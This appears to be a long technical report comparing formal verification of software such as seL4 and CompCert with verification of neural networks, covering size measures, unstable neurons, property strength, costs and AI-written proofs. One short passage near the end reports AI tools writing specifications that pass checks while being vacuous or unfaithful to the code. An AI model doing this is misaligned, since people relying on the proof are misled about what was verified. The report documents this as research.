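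Counting machine instructions removes differences of language and layout, but one compiled version of a program can be much harder to verify than another of almost the same size. Early runs of the tool that checks seL4's machine code against its C code covered the kernel compiled at two optimisation levels. At the lower level, the kernel had 11,736 instructions, and the tool proved 234 of 260 functions in an hour. At the higher level, the kernel had only 5 percent more instructions, but the tool proved just 145 of 225 functions and took more than four hours. The compiler had restructured loops and merged functions into the code that called them, which made the machine code harder to match to the C code.

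### Paths and linear regions

A path is one sequence of branches that a program can take. For a list of n numbers, the list-checking function described at the start has n(n − 1)/2 + 1 paths, because it can stop at any pair or reach the end. A list of 100 numbers gives 4,951 paths, and the total has no useful upper limit because n can be very large. But the proof needs only a few lines, because a loop invariant covers every pass through the loop at once. The number of paths therefore measures the work of a tool that checks paths one by one, but not that of someone who finds an invariant.

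The counterpart in a ReLU network is a linear region, a set of inputs for which the same neurons are on, so the network computes a single linear formula. The small network worked by hand has three regions, because its second neuron is never on while the first is off. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) describes a method that lists the regions of networks used to show that a controlled system stays safe. Listing the regions took longer when there were more of them and took up most of the total running time. The number of linear regions is thus a good measure for this kind of method, but a verifier with tight bounds can cover many regions in one step.

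### Parameters and neurons

A network's parameter count is how many values training could adjust, and its neuron count is how many times it applies a nonlinear function. The two counts can differ greatly even within one network. The first layer of VGGNet-16 has 3.2 million neurons but only 1,792 parameters, because it reuses the same weights at every position in the image. A later layer has 4,096 neurons and 103 million parameters, about three quarters of the network's total.

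Parameters also vary in how much information they hold. In one of the competition's traffic-sign networks, Ladner and colleagues count 1,772,896 weights that can only be +1 or −1, and 2,368 ordinary parameters. The network fits into 0.23 megabytes if each restricted weight is stored as one bit, while the same number of ordinary parameters would need 7.1 megabytes.

The competition's two-level lattice networks are a more extreme case. They have up to 67 million parameters, about half as many as VGGNet-16, but only two inputs and one output. The largest ones combine 64 linear functions of the inputs:

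```
f_i(x) = a_i x_1 + b_i x_2 + c_i        for i = 1, ..., 64
y      = the largest, over 64 groups, of the smallest f_i(x) in the group
```

The 64 linear functions need 192 numbers, and 4,096 yes-or-no choices determine which functions belong to which group. Together they take up 1,280 bytes, whereas 67 million parameters take up 268 megabytes.

Most of the parameters are zeros that result from the file format. A lattice network has many separate computation paths, but many verifiers accept only fully connected networks, in which each neuron has a weight for every neuron in the previous layer. The benchmark's proposer therefore combined the paths into one network and set the weights between different paths to zero. Where 64 equally wide paths run side by side, at least 63 of every 64 weights are zero.

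A verifier designed for these networks can avoid most of the apparent complexity. Suppose it must prove that y never exceeds a limit t. This property fails exactly when, for some input, every function in at least one group is above t. Each equation f_i(x) = t describes a line in the plane of the two inputs, and 64 lines divide the plane into at most 2,081 regions. Within a region, each function stays on the same side of t, so the verifier needs to check each region only once.

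FastBATLLNN, a verifier described in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, lists regions in this way. For a fixed number of inputs, its running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. The number of inputs matters much more, because the same 64 functions could produce 8.3 million regions with five inputs. FastBATLLNN works only for lattice networks and for properties that limit each output separately.

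### Depth and the number of inputs

Depth, the number of layers, shows how many times a verifier's approximation errors can build up. This buildup was a serious problem for transformers but not for LipNeXt. The closest counterpart in a compiler is the number of passes. The source listing in CompCert (2025) has 20. Each additional pass needs its own proof but adds no approximation error, so passes and layers make verification difficult in different ways.

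The number of varying inputs depends partly on how someone writes the property. The MetaRoom benchmark involves a camera that moves or turns very slightly, by as little as a hundred-thousandth of a metre. A single number describes the movement, but the specification gives separate lower and upper bounds for 5,376 pixel values, so the count could be one or 5,376. The pixel bounds also allow images that no camera movement could produce, which makes the property stronger and harder to prove than necessary.

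Counting inputs also leaves out how much each input can vary. The measure can't be applied to a kernel at all, because programs can call the kernel any number of times, in any order.

### Why unstable neurons are a better guide to difficulty

A verifier only has to split unstable neurons. A neuron that is always off outputs zero, so the verifier can remove it. One that is always on passes on its weighted sum, so the verifier can merge it into the next layer. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) uses both steps to build a smaller network for the same verification task.

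A verifier may have to examine up to 2^k combinations for a network with k unstable neurons. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that tighter bounds can greatly reduce this worst case. If they show that ten of these neurons are stable, the maximum falls by a factor of 1,024, while removing ten parameters has no comparable effect.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) measured how well the number of unstable neurons predicts running time. It verified classifiers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows averages over the test images. The fourth column gives the number of digits that the bounds alone ruled out as possible answers.

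| Network and training method | ReLU neurons | Unstable neurons | Digits ruled out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, linear bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, linear bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Two fully connected layers, attacks | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| One fully connected layer, semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

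The total number of neurons is a poor predictor of verification time. The network with 500 neurons took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, and therefore the same number of parameters, but one took 39 times as long as the other. The number of unstable neurons is a better predictor, since the three slow networks have about 300 or more and the two fast ones have at most 121.

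The number of unstable neurons still does not predict verification time precisely. The slowest network has fewer unstable neurons than either of the other two slow ones. One likely reason it took longest is that its bounds ruled out no digits, so the verifier had to compare the correct answer with every alternative. Five networks are also too few to establish a general formula.

Solvers usually do far less work than the worst case would require. With 121 unstable neurons, the network in the second row could have about 3 × 10³⁶ combinations, but the solver examined an average of only 1.9 subproblems. As in the small network worked by hand, bounds often prove the property after few splits or none.

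The number of unstable neurons also depends on the specification and the method for computing bounds, not just on the network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) defines stability relative to a specification, which includes ε. Deciding exactly whether a neuron is stable is very hard, so verifiers count a neuron as unstable unless their bounds show that it is stable. When Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds for the network in the second row over all possible images instead of only those near the test image, the average number of subproblems rose from 1.9 to 650, and the time from 3.5 to 58 seconds.

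Developers can reduce the number of unstable neurons during training, as *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) proposes. The resulting proof applies to the newly trained network, so this method does not help someone who needs a guarantee for an existing one. The number of unstable neurons is also a better measure for ReLU networks than for transformers, where splits never make the bounds exact.

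### Bytes, operations and length of specification

Bytes are the most obvious common unit, since programs and networks are both files. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,300 parameters, which take up 53 kilobytes at four bytes each. seL4's machine code takes up 47 kilobytes at four bytes per Arm instruction. The two are almost the same size, even though the network computes a fixed formula with five inputs and seL4 manages a computer.

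File size can also include padding, as it does for the lattice networks. The length of the shortest program that produces a file, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, would avoid this problem. No algorithm can compute it for every file, but ordinary compression gives an upper limit on it. Even so, Kolmogorov complexity would measure only how much information a file holds, not how difficult it is to verify.

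Operations per run can also be counted for both networks and programs. VGGNet-16 performs about 15.5 billion multiplications for each picture. The ten-line list-checking function performs 5 billion comparisons on a list of 100,000 different numbers, but its correctness proof is the same as for a list of ten. The number of operations measures running time, and repeating a step does not necessarily make the proof longer.

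The length of a specification shows how much behaviour someone had to describe, but the format can also inflate that length. seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines. If every value in a picture can change, a specification for VGGNet-16 in the competition's format needs 301,056 bounds on the inputs and 999 comparisons between outputs. A person could state the same property in one sentence, given the picture and ε.

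### Four systems compared

The table applies these measures to two programs and two networks. The program figures describe versions from around 2009, except for CompCert's number of passes.

| Measure | seL4 | CompCert | ACAS Xu network | VGGNet-16 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 9,300, of which 7,500 verified | About 5,900 | A few dozen | A few dozen | seL4 |
| Learned parameters | 0 | 0 | 13,300 | 138 million | VGGNet-16 |
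| ReLU neurons | 0 | 0 | 300 | 13.6 million | VGGNet-16 |
| Bytes | 47 kB of machine code | About 200 kB of source code | 53 kB | 550 MB | VGGNet-16 |
| Passes or layers | 2 refinement steps | 20 passes | 7 layers | 16 layers | CompCert |
| Input | Any sequence of calls | Any program in a subset of C | 5 numbers | 150,528 numbers | seL4 and CompCert, with no fixed limit |
| Operations per run | A few hundred processor cycles to pass a message | Depends on the program compiled | 13,000 multiplications | 15.5 billion multiplications | VGGNet-16 for these examples |
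| Specification as written | 4,900 lines | About 4,200 lines for all its languages | At most 10 input bounds and a few comparisons | Up to 301,056 input bounds and 999 comparisons | VGGNet-16 |

Trustworthy Systems gives seL4's line count. The figure for CompCert is 14 percent of its 42,000 lines of Rocq and replaces an earlier, slightly lower estimate based on the length of its proofs. CompCert's size in bytes assumes 35 characters per line. Parts of CompCert have since changed substantially, so these figures do not describe the current version.

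The ranking reverses between the first row and the fourth. seL4 has the most lines of code but the fewest bytes, while VGGNet-16 has hardly any code of its own but by far the most bytes. The byte figure for seL4 counts its machine code. Its source code would take up about 330 kilobytes, estimated the same way as CompCert's, which would make seL4 larger than the ACAS Xu network.

### Which figures to report

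Bytes are the closest to a fair measure because they mean the same thing for networks and programs. They can describe how much material a theorem covers, but they are not suitable for ranking verification achievements. A better description also includes the figures that matter for each kind of system and the property proved.

The useful measures of a program's size are the number of lines of code the proof covers, excluding proof text, and the length of the specification. If the proof starts from machine code, the number of instructions should replace the number of lines. For a network, the useful measures are the number of parameters without padding, how many inputs vary and by how much, and the typical number of unstable neurons. Counting unstable neurons adds little work because verifiers compute the necessary bounds anyway, but a report should name the method that computed them.

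Such an entry for seL4 in 2009 would list 7,500 lines of C, a 4,900-line specification and a proof of functional correctness. The entry for the largest MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues tested would list 48,064 neurons, 784 inputs that can each vary by 0.1, and an average of 312 unstable neurons. It would also list the property, local robustness, which the verifier proved or refuted for all but about one of the 10,000 test images. An entry for VGGNet-16 would still lack the number of unstable neurons and ε, the amount each input can vary.

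## How strong are the properties proved of networks and of programs?

Functional correctness is far stronger than any property researchers have proved of a large image classifier or language model. It specifies what a program does with every input it may receive, and other proofs can build on it. Local robustness, the property usually proved of large networks, means only that the network's answer stays the same within a tiny region around one example. Researchers have proved stronger properties of networks, but most of those networks have only a few thousand parameters.

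### Three axes of strength

Theorems about computer systems differ in strength in three main ways:

- Coverage is how many inputs the theorem holds for.
- Behaviour is how much the theorem determines about the output for each of those inputs.
- Composition is whether another proof can use the theorem as a step.

The theorem about the list-checking function is strong in all three ways. It holds for every list and determines the answer for each. A booking program could call the function to check that no two passengers have the same seat number, and a proof about the booking program could then rely on the function's specification instead of its code. Klein and colleagues used composition on a much larger scale, since seL4's security theorems build on the proof of its functional correctness. A later proof about a hand-optimised shortcut for passing messages between programs also builds on that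 proof.

The no-crash property has wide coverage but constrains behaviour very little. It is almost worthless for a network, because most networks perform the same additions and multiplications in the same order for every input. A proof that the code running VGGNet-16 never crashes would therefore hold for any weights, even random ones.

| Property | Coverage | Behaviour | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
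| Functional correctness | Every allowed input | Everything in the specification | Other proofs can use the specification in place of the code |
| No-crash property | Every allowed input, sometimes up to a size limit | Only that the program does not crash | Rules out crashes in a larger program, but gives no information about results |
| Whole-domain property | Every input in the operating range | Usually a limit on one or a few outputs | Possible with a model of the system around the network |
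| Local robustness | Inputs within ε of one example | The answer does not change | Only for inputs known to be that close to the example |

Local robustness theorems are hard to use in proofs about larger systems because a new photograph is almost never within ε of one that a verifier has already checked. A proof about a whole car, for example, could not use a robustness theorem about a test photograph.

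### How much of the input space one robustness proof covers

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, the possible pictures form a cube with 3,072 dimensions and a volume of 1. With ε = 1/255, each value can move by 1/255 in either direction, so the proof covers an interval at most 2/255 wide in each dimension. Its share of the cube is therefore at most

```
(2/255)^3072 = 10^(3072 × log10(2/255)) = 10^(3072 × −2.1055) ≈ 10^−6468
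```

Proofs for all 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 would raise the share only to about 10^−6463.

The region still contains far more pictures than anyone could test. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the region includes three settings of each value, or two if the value is 0 or 255. That gives about 3^3072, or 10^1466, pictures.

Volume is also a poor measure of coverage, because almost every point in the cube is coloured noise that no camera would produce. In 3,072 dimensions, even a region that included 99 percent of the range of every value would fill only 0.99^3072 of the cube, or about 4 × 10^−14.

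A fairer measure would be the share of realistic pictures that the proof covers. Nobody can calculate this exactly, but it must be very small, since the region leaves out most other photographs of the same object. Making the picture 2 percent brighter raises a pixel value of 200 by four, while the proof allows a change of one. A slight shift of the camera changes the values along every edge by much more. The figure of 10^−6468 exaggerates the problem, but a local proof still covers little beyond its own example.

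Certified accuracy is a more useful measure of coverage. If the test images are a random sample of what the classifier will encounter, a certified accuracy of 66 percent on 10,000 images estimates, to within about one percentage point, the share of new images on which the classifier will be both right and provably robust. This is a statistical conclusion drawn from many strict proofs, and it does not identify which new images belong to the 66 percent.

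### ACAS Xu's ten properties

The 45 ACAS Xu networks advise unmanned aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has five inputs, which are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The networks' ten standard properties come from *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier of the same name.

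Each property covers a range of encounters and not just the surroundings of one example. How much behaviour it determines varies:

- If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.
- If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict".
- If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn.

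The second property rules out one of the five answers but allows a turn in either direction. The third determines the answer, but it applies to only one of the 45 networks and a limited set of encounters. The ten properties together therefore leave most of the networks' behaviour unspecified.

The lookup table could in principle provide a much fuller specification, because it contains an answer for every encounter on a grid. The verifier found an input on which one network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network. But requiring agreement everywhere could make the system worse, because the table changes its advice in steps, while the networks respond continuously and sometimes perform better than the table.

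Even a short property about five numbers can be wrong. One of the ten properties requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The verifier found violations in 35 networks and proved the property for only one. The researchers then judged the violations acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice and so may keep advising a turn for a while.

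### Proofs that extend through time

Some of the strongest theorems about networks concern controllers, because a proof about one step can cover a run of any length. A safety certificate is a network that marks a set of states as safe. A competition benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe requires that, for every state in a bounded state space, a marked state must satisfy the safety constraint and the system must never move from a marked state to an unmarked one.

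For example, suppose a tank overflows at 10 metres and the certificate marks all levels up to 9 metres. The first requirement holds because 9 is less than 10. The second holds if the controller always drains enough water to keep the level at or below 9 metres for another minute. If both hold, a tank that starts at 5 metres will never overflow. The marked set works like the loop invariant in the list-checking function, where a proof about one pass covered every pass.

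The benchmark's certificates have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Three tools settled all twelve instances, proving six and refuting six. The benchmark includes a first version and a fine-tuned version of each certificate, so the even split may mean that only the fine-tuned versions are valid.

Lyapunov stability is a property of systems that settle near a target state. To prove it, researchers look for a function whose value is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. Programmers use a similar argument to prove that a loop ends, by finding a whole number that shrinks on each pass and cannot go below zero.

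The drone benchmark with 275 parameters uses this method. Each instance covers the states in a ring, c₁ < V(x) < c₂, so proofs for neighbouring rings can be combined to cover a larger region. The theorems describe a simulated drone, whose motion is computed by a small network trained to imitate a standard model of a real drone. They apply to a real drone only if the imitation is accurate enough.

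### Robustness everywhere at once

Local robustness cannot usefully be strengthened by requiring it around every possible input, because no useful classifier could meet that requirement. Any classifier that gives more than one answer must change its answer somewhere, and two inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, avoid this problem by ignoring answers that the network gives with low confidence. Confidence here means the largest of the probabilities that softmax calculates from the network's outputs. For inputs x and y, a distance ε and a confidence threshold τ, their property is:

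```
if |x − y| ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(y) > τ, then class(x) = class(y)
```

For example, a classifier with a single input x and outputs x and 0 chooses the first class when x is positive and the second when x is negative. Its confidence exceeds 75 percent only when x is above 1.1 or below −1.1. Two inputs that it puts in different classes with that much confidence are therefore at least 2.2 apart, so the property holds for τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5.

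To prove this property for a real network, a verifier has to follow two inputs at once. Treating them as independent would lose the fact that they are close together. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, Athavale and colleagues write the pair as

```
x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b
y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c        with a, b and c between −1 and 1
```

The shared term keeps the inputs close together, since x − y = 0.05(b − c) is never more than 0.1 in size. The researchers proved in Isabelle that this encoding contains exactly the intended pairs. Their tool, TwoSafe, then separately bounds the difference between the two runs throughout the network.

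The largest network verified with TwoSafe identifies activities such as walking or standing from 561 sensor values. It has 500 ReLU neurons, whereas the earlier method had handled only 15. TwoSafe proved the property for ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.9 over the whole input space, where each input ranges from −1 to 1, in about 11 seconds. It found a counterexample at τ = 0.6.

The result for an ACAS Xu network is weaker. It covers less than a thousandth of the input space, and the researchers found no input in that region on which the network reaches the required confidence. If no such input exists, the theorem is true only because it applies to no inputs. Even when a network is confident, global robustness, like local robustness, does not imply that its answers are right.

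### Proving how often a network is right

Some tasks have an exact specification that a trained network almost meets. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and 8,320 parameters, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, they are right for 99.92 percent of inputs. A typical one is therefore not functionally correct, but a theorem can still give a lower bound on its accuracy over all inputs.

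The network has only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so running it on all of them counts as a proof. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. To find shorter proofs, the researchers first worked out how the networks solve the task. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4. An input of 40 therefore gets 53 percent of the attention when the other three inputs are 39, and almost all of it when they are 30.

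One shorter proof uses this structure to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It then assumes that their effects combine in the worst possible way. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 2^25 |
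| Use more of the explanation and check less | 70.2% | 2^21 |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third needs 16 times fewer operations than the second but loses 25 points, because the explanation does not match the network exactly and the proof must allow for the worst case at every mismatch. Gross and colleagues expect such errors to build up quickly as a network gets more parts, and the same difficulty arises in verifying deep transformers.

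A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound, so the method can also test how well researchers understand a network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses this use and mentions follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. An accuracy theorem for a language model would first need a definition of the right answer and a probability for each text. Weighting all word sequences equally would mostly measure performance on nonsense, much as weighting all possible images equally mostly measures performance on noise.

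### The price of robustness in accuracy

Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 95 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but verifiers can prove very little about them. Certified training penalises loose bounds, which makes proofs easier but also makes it harder for the network to fit the data.

The 2026 competition included networks trained this way. The table shows their results on 10,000 test pictures, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. The last column is the share of pictures classified correctly, minus the shares certified and unsettled.

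| Pictures and ε | Network | Correct | Certified accuracy | Unsettled | Correct but not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
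| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

Making a network robust to larger changes reduces its accuracy much more. Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the standard-width network's accuracy by 26 percentage points and its certified accuracy by 31. At 8/255 the network misclassifies more than two in five ordinary pictures, so few people would want to use it despite its guarantees.

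Part of the gap between accuracy and certified accuracy comes from the verifier. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points below the standard one's, but the verifier left more than twice as many pictures unsettled for the wide network. If both networks were robust on all their unsettled pictures, the wide one would be ahead, with 74.6 percent against 72.6. A larger network can therefore be more robust than a smaller one but have a weaker guarantee.

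Making an ordinary program verifiable causes no comparable loss of accuracy. Fixing a bug that blocks a proof makes the program more correct, though designers may have to leave out features to keep the proof manageable.

### Why nobody can prove that a network recognises pedestrians

A carmaker would like a proof that its vision system recognises pedestrians, but nobody can specify which pictures show a pedestrian. People would disagree about some cases, such as a life-size poster of a person or a cyclist pushing a bicycle.

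A set of labelled photographs cannot replace the specification because it gives the right answer only for the photographs in it. A second network could label all other pictures, but a proof based on its labels would show only that the two networks agree.

For object detectors, researchers therefore verify robustness instead. One competition benchmark uses a simplified detector for 52-by-52-pixel images and requires that, after any permitted change to the image, at least one predicted box still identify the same object. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 instances. These proofs do not show whether the detector would find the object in a new photograph.

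Another approach is to specify the scene instead of the picture. One benchmark models an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that control the surroundings. A generator network turns these into a picture, which the controller uses to steer. The property requires the steering to stay close to a simple formula over a range of positions. α,β-CROWN proved 59 of 60 instances and refuted the other. The theorem depends on the generator, and there is again no specification for checking that its pictures resemble every real view from the aircraft.

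### Specifications of programs can be wrong too

A kernel's specification may also fail to describe what people want, which is one reason the seL4 team added security theorems. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that people must make many choices before they can prove anything. For a queue that several threads share, they have to decide whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether memory can run out and which operations other threads can interrupt.

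The problem has become more pressing now that AI systems write specifications as well as proofs. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI tool had to formalise a deliberately false step, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the correct value is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number, and since no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, the false statement became provable. The resulting theorem is vacuous, as the ACAS Xu robustness theorem would be if the network never reached the required confidence.

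Formal models of existing software can also fail to match the code. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a data store that keeps copies on several computers, it returned essentially the published description of the protocol Etcd uses. This formal model passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but only about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

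These failures show that a proof of functional correctness is only as good as its specification. People can read a kernel's specification, find a mistake and correct it, but no one has even a draft specification for detecting pedestrians. This difference comes from the task rather than the technology, because a pedestrian detector written by hand in C would also lack a specification, while the transformers that find the largest of four numbers have one.

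### Size against strength

Comparing sizes within each field shows how much strength costs without requiring a common unit for programs and networks.

| System | Property | Size of a leading example |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Functional correctness | About 10,000 lines (seL4) |
| Program | No run-time errors | 132,000 lines (Airbus A340) |
| Network | Stability of a controlled system | 275 parameters |
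| Network | Safety over a whole state space | Up to 4,000 parameters |
| Network | Minimum accuracy over all inputs | 8,320 parameters |
| Network | Limits on advice over ranges of encounters | 13,300 parameters (ACAS Xu) |
| Network | Global robustness over the whole input space | 500 neurons, or about 284,000 parameters if they form one layer |
| Network | Local robustness | 138 million parameters (VGGNet-16), or 2.1 billion with a structure designed for the proof |

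The two programs differ in size by a factor of about 13, while VGGNet-16 is about 35,000 times as large as the largest network with a safety certificate. The comparison is rough because controllers are also small for practical reasons. But covering a wide range of inputs does make networks harder to verify, because more neurons are unstable over a whole operating range than near a single photograph. A loop invariant can cover every input to a program without a similar increase in difficulty.

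Some larger networks do have strong guarantees. The competition's computer-systems benchmark, whose networks have up to 37 million parameters, includes two that act as database indexes. Such a network predicts where the record with a given key is stored. The sorted database already determines the right position, so the specification only has to limit the prediction's error. Once proved, that limit also guarantees that the database can find the record by searching a short stretch around the prediction. α,β-CROWN proved every instance in the benchmark. A network can therefore be fairly large and still have a useful guarantee if it has few inputs and someone can specify the right answer.

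## What does each proof cost, and what checks it?

Proving the seL4 kernel correct took about 20 person-years, whereas a verifier can prove or disprove many properties of a neural network in seconds without human help. But the seL4 proof covers every input, and a small program checks each step. A network proof usually covers one small region, no longer applies once someone retrains the network, and is only as reliable as the large tool that found it. In 2026 AI greatly reduced the labour needed for both kinds of proof, so people now read even less of the work and depend more on the checker.

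### Person-years for seL4 and CompCert

Published figures for seL4 range from 11 to 25 person-years because they cover different work. Klein gives about 25 for the whole project, including exploratory work and models the team later abandoned. Klein and colleagues give about 20, spread over four years, for the initial verification. The 2009 paper on seL4 also gives 20 and attributes 11 to the proof of the kernel itself, which Klein puts at about 12. Most of the rest went into tools and libraries, such as a memory model and a program that translates C into Isabelle.

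Klein estimated that the same team, which already has those tools, could verify a similar kernel in 8 to 10 person-years, or about $230 per line of code. The original project cost about $700 per line in total, and the kernel proof alone less than $350. Klein cites $1,000 per line for a high-level security certification under the Common Criteria, an international standard, but concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, since certification involves more than proof and mostly concerns security properties. Klein and colleagues put the cost of seL4 at about five times that of good conventional engineering for embedded systems.

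Researchers commonly cite about six person-years of work for a version of CompCert with 100,000 lines of Rocq. That is roughly 17,000 lines per person-year, the same rate as seL4 if we count only the 12 person-years spent on the kernel. The match may be partly coincidental, because a line of Rocq and a line of Isabelle do not represent the same amount of work.

### How effort grows with size

Klein and colleagues used the seL4 project's records to look for ways of predicting the cost of a proof. They found three relationships:

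- Functions with longer specifications had proportionally longer C code.
- Longer proofs took proportionally more person-weeks to write.
- The length of a lemma's proof grew with the square of the number of definitions in its statement.

Together, these results suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A system of a million lines is about 100 times as long as seL4. If its specification were also 100 times as long, the proof would take 10,000 times as much work, or 120,000 person-years.

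That figure is not a forecast, because the third relationship describes individual lemmas rather than whole programs, and it holds only after discounting definitions that the proof never uses. A later study of Isabelle's public archive found a good fit in only about 50 of some 200 entries, although most of those 50 concerned software. If the million lines consisted of 100 separate parts, each as hard to verify as seL4 and with simple connections between them, the work would grow only 100-fold, to 1,200 person-years. Klein expects application software to be easier to divide in this way than a microkernel.

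Weaker properties also take less work to prove. Klein gives the example of Verve, an operating system whose developers used a type system to prove memory safety down to the assembly code. This took much less effort than a proof of functional correctness.

### Cheap proofs that have to be repeated

A network verifier needs very little labour for each instance, because a script can write the specifications for thousands of images and the verifier runs without supervision. The main requirement is computing time, which has fallen sharply for small networks. Some ACAS Xu queries took days in 2017, and the best tools now answer most of them in seconds.

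Much of this improvement comes from better methods. On one ACAS Xu instance in the 2026 competition, PyRAT took 2 seconds, nnenum 39 and ACT 99, on machines of equal cost. The time limits that Ladner and colleagues list for all 3,618 instances add up to 147.5 hours. At a few dollars per machine-hour, running one verifier on the whole competition would cost a few hundred dollars. The comparable figure for seL4 is $6 million to $7 million, at Klein's rate of $700 per line.

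Verifying image classifiers takes much longer. On the six competition networks with certified training, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. Those tasks alone used about 832 hours, or 35 days, on one machine.

Retraining a network changes its weights, so the old bounds no longer apply and the verifier has to process every picture again. New pictures also need new proofs. The seL4 proof needs repairs when the code changes, but not when the kernel runs on new data.

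Network verification also requires people to build the verifier, configure it and sometimes change the network to suit it, and solver times don't include this work. For example, some database indexes use a tree of small networks, in which one network chooses which to run next. Verifiers could not easily handle that choice, so the benchmark's proposers trained a single larger network to do the same job, and their proof applies only to this replacement.

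### What AI changed in 2026

AI has done the most to reduce the labour of writing program proofs. Claude wrote the proofs for Anthropic and Theorem's project in a few weeks. They mostly rule out crashes in programs that test 123 libraries. Smith reports 180 million lines of proof, which would have taken 18,000 person-years at seL4's overall rate of 10,000 lines per person-year. People would have written far shorter proofs, so this comparison greatly exaggerates the labour saved, but writing even those by hand would have been impractical.

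This kind of work uses a lot of computing instead of labour. If an average line has ten tokens, the finished proofs contain about 1.8 billion tokens. Failed attempts and the model's reasoning would add to that total, although scripts may have generated some of the text with less computing.

Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, describe a smaller project with a stronger property. They asked an AI agent to write an interpreter for all 47 instructions of a basic RISC-V processor. It wrote 1,859 lines of Rocq without human help in 30 minutes, including the program, its specifications and their proofs. A person working at the rate of the seL4 kernel proof would need more than a month to write as many lines. But the task was easier than verifying a kernel, because each instruction could have its own short proof.

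The agent proved that when the interpreter runs an instruction that jumps to another part of the program, it computes the right destination, saves the right return address and leaves memory and the other registers unchanged. A tool then translated the Rocq program into C++. The guarantee holds only if that translation is correct, and it does not cover the surrounding C++ code, which handles input and output. The researchers tested the complete program on 98.2 million inputs and found no crashes.

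The same agent failed to finish within 30 minutes using Dafny, a language designed to reduce the work of verification. Dafny uses SMT solvers to find many proof steps automatically, but people still have to supply hints when a solver fails. Fang and Xiong suggest that Rocq suited the agent better because it displays exactly what remains to be proved, whereas a solver that runs out of time gives little guidance. If further tests confirm this, AI may work best with different verification tools than people do.

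AI can also build the verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines most of the field's established methods, including zonotopes, linear bounds and branch and bound, with a new solver that runs on graphics cards. In the competition's main track it scored 2,278.6 points, just behind the 2,344.0 of α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research by several universities. Bak's older verifier, nnenum, scored 489.3, but the comparison is not controlled because nnenum entered only about half as many benchmarks and did not use a graphics card.

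Vibecheck's success shows that turning other researchers' published techniques into a competitive tool no longer requires a large team, though it does not mean that AI could have invented those techniques in two months.

### How far a proof assistant can be trusted

AI-written proofs are useful only if something reliable checks them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model produces nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. In a proof assistant, the checker is a small kernel.

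Klein points out that people still have to examine seL4's high-level specification, the properties proved about it and the model of C. Other projects can reuse the model of C, so people don't have to examine it from scratch.

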